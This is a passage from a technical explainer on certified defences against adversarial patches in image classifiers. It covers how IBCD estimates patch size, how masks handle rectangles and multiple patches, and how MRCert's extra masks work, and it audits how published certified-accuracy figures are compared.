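The loss in certified accuracy from using larger masks depends on the size of the margin. Certification checks only the masks, so the results for larger patches measure this loss directly. Masks for a 2% patch certify 62.1% of ImageNet, while the matching masks for a 3% patch certify 59.0%, about 3 percentage points less. Masks for a 64-pixel patch, which has twice the width and four times the area of the 2% patch, certify 46.1%, a loss of 16 points.

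### Estimating the size from the image

IBCD, the method in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, is meant for patches of unknown size. It still assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image, and works roughly as follows:

1. Apply masks large enough for the biggest allowed patch. If all the answers match the unmasked one, treat the image as clean.
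2. Otherwise add second masks, as in double masking, and record the label of a mask whose second-round answers all agree.
3. Repeat with smaller masks until no mask passes this test, or one passes with a different label.
4. Take the last size that worked as the patch size and run PatchCleanser with it.

The paper claims that a mask passes the test exactly when it is at least as large as the patch. Its proof assumes that the network misclassifies the image whenever any pixel of the patch is visible. A real attacker doesn't have to make such a patch. Suppose a 60-pixel patch stops working once a 40-pixel mask hides its centre. That mask can pass the test, and the search may return 40 pixels. PatchCleanser's masks for a 40-pixel patch do not hide a 60-pixel patch at every position, so the certificate is invalid.

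The experiments do not test this assumption, because they simulate a patch that always misleads the network when any part of it is visible. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the results were:

| True patch width | Average estimate | Certified accuracy with true width | Certified accuracy with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| 50 | 85 | 53.2% | 31.9% |
| 70 | 107 | 43.4% | 22.9% |
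| 90 | 131 | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| 110 | 141 | 22.0% | 9.6% |

The average estimate is always too large, which is the safe direction, but the estimate for a particular image could still be too small. The results for the transformer on CIFAR-10 are even less informative, because its clean accuracy was 10% to 13%, close to guessing among ten classes.

The search also gives no guarantee beyond that of its first masks. If the clean image passes PatchCleanser's certification test with those large masks, ordinary double masking already returns the correct label for any patch covering up to a quarter of the image. If the image fails the test, the label recorded in step 2 may be wrong, and the later steps rely on that label.

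An operator who knows only that a patch covers at most a quarter of the image can use masks for a 112-pixel patch and skip the search. PatchCleanser certifies 20.5% of ImageNet this way. An estimated size may help in investigating an attack, but the proof requires a maximum size.

### Other shapes and several patches

A certificate for a square patch limits the patch's height and width, not just its area. A strip 5 pixels high and 100 pixels wide has less than half the area of a 32-pixel square, but a 64-pixel-wide mask cannot cover it.

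Xiang and colleagues measured the cost of covering more shapes and more patches on 500 random ImageNet images:

| Attacker's patch | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% | 68.2% |
| Any rectangle covering at most 1% | 49.8% |
| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

With 500 images, each figure could be off by about 4 points. The first figure, for example, is 66.4% on the full validation set. The large gaps between the rows are unlikely to be due to chance, because every row uses the same images.

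One percent of the image is 502 pixels, and rectangles of that area range from long strips to a 22-pixel square. Six shapes are enough to cover them all:

| Height of the patch | Greatest possible width | Shape that contains it (height × width) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5 × 224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12 × 83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23 × 38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39 × 20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84 × 12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224 × 5 |

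A patch 10 pixels high, for instance, can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12 by 83 shape. The defender builds a covering mask set for each of the six shapes and combines the six sets into one. Double masking then works as before, but the network has to classify the image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs of different shapes.

This certificate covers only rectangles with sides parallel to the image's edges. If the 5 by 100 strip is turned 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 75 pixels wide and high. The operator should therefore measure the upright box around a possible sticker instead of the sticker's area.

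Defending against K patches requires applying K masks at once in the first round, one for each patch, and 2K for certification. Certifying against two patches therefore requires combinations of up to four masks, as in PatchCURE's two-patch test.

With 36 masks, there are 82,251 four-mask combinations if masks can repeat. Repeating a mask does not change the picture, so only 66,711 of the pictures are distinct, about 100 times the 666 for a single patch.

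Certified accuracy is 17 points lower for two 1% square patches than for one 2% square patch, although the total area is the same. If the defence uses 36 masks, four masks for 1% patches can hide about a quarter of the image, while two masks for a 2% patch hide at most 16%. A claim that gives only the total area of the patches is therefore incomplete.

### An image that may already contain a patch

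PatchCleanser's 62.1% was measured on labelled test images and does not guarantee anything about a particular image in deployment. Zhou and colleagues credit the condition for a guarantee about an individual image to Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. That paper is about protecting networks that label every pixel of an image, but the condition also applies to ordinary classifiers.

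Write x̂ for the incoming image and D for the defended model. The operator checks that

D(z) = D(x̂) for every z in A(x̂).

If x̂ contains at most one patch of the allowed size, A(x̂) includes the original image, so the patch has not changed the defended model's answer.

Column voting relies on the same reasoning when it certifies an incoming image whose top class leads by enough votes, but ordinary double masking has a problem. Without a label, its natural check is whether the network gives the same answer on the unmasked image and under every pair of masks.

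Suppose a clean image passes this check with the label "dog", and a patch then makes the undefended network predict "cat". One of the masks hides the patch. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, so the network predicts "dog". This differs from the unmasked prediction, so the check fails. Double masking still returns the correct label, but the operator gets no certificate for it. The same happens with every successful patch on an image that was certified when clean.

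Comparing the predictions on the masked images only with one another would remove this contradiction. But this change would help only if the patch fooled the network on the unmasked image and not under any of the masks, and a competent attacker can easily avoid that case.

### MRCert's extra masks

MRCert, the 2026 defence by Zhou and colleagues, solves this problem by using more masks when the image appears to contain a patch. It chooses the label as follows:

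1. If the network gives the same answer on the unmasked image and under every pair of masks, return that answer.
2. Otherwise look for one mask whose answer stays the same whichever two masks the program adds. If there is one, return its answer.
3. Otherwise look for a pair of masks whose answer stays the same whichever two masks the program adds. If there is one, return its answer.
4. If all of this fails, return the unmasked answer.

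A label from step 1 receives a certificate if every combination of three masks gives the same answer as the unmasked image. A label from step 2 receives one if the answer under at least one mask stays the same whichever three more masks the program adds. Labels from steps 3 and 4 receive no certificate.

The number of masks follows from the condition on A(x̂). If x̂ is clean, an image in A(x̂) contains at most one patch. One mask hides it, and step 2 adds two more to confirm the answer. If x̂ already contains a patch, an image in A(x̂) can contain a second one. Two masks hide both patches, and step 3 adds two more.

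A test on clean images can predict how often attacked images will receive certificates. If every combination of four masks gives the correct label on a clean image, every version of it with a single patch receives both the correct label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. On ImageNet, MRCert's results were:

| Measure on clean images | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch |
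|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Correct label with a certificate | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Round-trip certified | 38.7% | 15.6% |

With the same network, PatchCURE certified 63.5% and 53.4% of the clean images for the two patch sizes, but it cannot certify successfully attacked versions of them. MRCert therefore certifies fewer clean images in exchange for certificates under attack. MRCert's round-trip figures were much higher on ImageNette, the easier ten-class dataset, at 87.4% and 66.7%.

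Every MRCert certificate depends on the incoming image being clean or containing a single patch of the allowed size. If the image has a larger patch or a second one, the original image may lie outside A(x̂), so the certificate no longer shows that the label is unchanged. The operator cannot confirm from the image alone that the patch limits were met.

A consistently wrong network can also produce certificates for wrong labels, but the accuracies above count only correct labels. Before deployment, the operator should run MRCert on labelled images and count how many certified labels are wrong.

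The running example has 36 pixel masks, so checking all 66,711 pictures at 16.7 milliseconds each would take about 19 minutes per image. MRCert avoids this by using PatchCURE's restricted transformer, with 14 vertical strips and the split after the sixth layer. With PatchCURE's usual spacing, a 16-pixel patch needs 13 masks, each two strips wide. There are 1,092 combinations of up to four of these masks, and each requires running only the last six layers.

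Zhou and colleagues report that MRCert took 34 hours to certify the whole ImageNet validation set on one RTX 3090 graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. They list a similar time for PatchCleanser, 38 to 40 hours. However, the owner has to retrain the network with restricted attention. MRCert's proof does not require this, but Zhou and colleagues leave tests with other networks to future work.

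The strips also help explain the low figures for 32-pixel patches. At that patch size, each mask is three strips wide, so four masks can hide 12 of the 14 strips, compared with at most 8 for a 16-pixel patch.

### What must match before ranking two results

Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they answer the same question under similar conditions. The following differences can reverse a ranking:

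| What must match | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Patch size, shape and number | The same transformer with PatchCleanser certifies 66.4% for a 1% square and 59.0% for a 3% square. |
| Recovery or detection | A detection figure includes images on which an attacker can replace the answer with an alarm. |
| What the percentage counts | The 46% that Yatsura and colleagues report for recovery is a share of pixels, not of images. |
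| Test images | A sample of 500 images can be several points easier or harder than the full set. |
| Pretraining data and fine-tuning | A better-trained network can make a weaker defence look stronger. |
| Image resolution | Enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels gives the network 49 times as many pixels to process. |
| Hardware and batch size | A faster processor or larger batches can make a slower defence look faster. |

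Published timings for CIFAR-10 reflect differences in image size as well as differences between defences. Xiang and colleagues note that PatchCleanser uses 224-pixel images, PatchGuard's BagNet version uses 192-pixel images, and BagCert and column voting use the original 32-pixel images.

Timings can differ even for the same defence and dataset. In *PatchCleanser*, de-randomised smoothing took 4,740 milliseconds per ImageNet image, processing one image at a time on an RTX 2080 Ti. In *PATCHCURE*, it processed 1.5 images per second on an RTX A4000, or about 667 milliseconds per image. Software changes may also contribute to the sevenfold difference, so comparing the speed of two defences requires running both on the same machine with the same batch size.

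### Auditing a published claim

The abstract of *MRCert* claims 35.1% "adversarial certified accuracy" on ImageNet for a 16-pixel patch and states that PatchCURE "fails completely".

The patch is a single square covering 0.5% of the image, a quarter of the area in the running example. For a 32-pixel patch, the corresponding figure is 24.8%. The claim does not cover two patches or long strips.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random images, using 80 random starts and 150 steps per start, and kept the worst patch for each image. The undefended network still classified 14.6% of the attacked images correctly and misclassified the other 427. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 150 of those 427 images (35.1%) and for 44.2% of all 500.

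This is a result for one attack, not a lower bound. The attack targeted the network and ignored how MRCert chooses the label. The lower bound is the round-trip figure of 38.7%, which applies to all clean validation images and any single 16-pixel patch. It can be higher than 35.1% because the two percentages count different sets of images. The matching figure for the attacked sample is 44.2%, above the bound as expected.

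The comparison with PatchCURE is mostly fair, because both defences used the same trained network and the same attacked images. But "fails completely" refers only to certificates for images that the undefended network misclassified. PatchCURE correctly labelled 67.6% of the attacked images and MRCert 62.4%. In this test, PatchCURE would have been better for an operator who needs only the correct label, but an operator who has to know which individual answers to trust would need MRCert.
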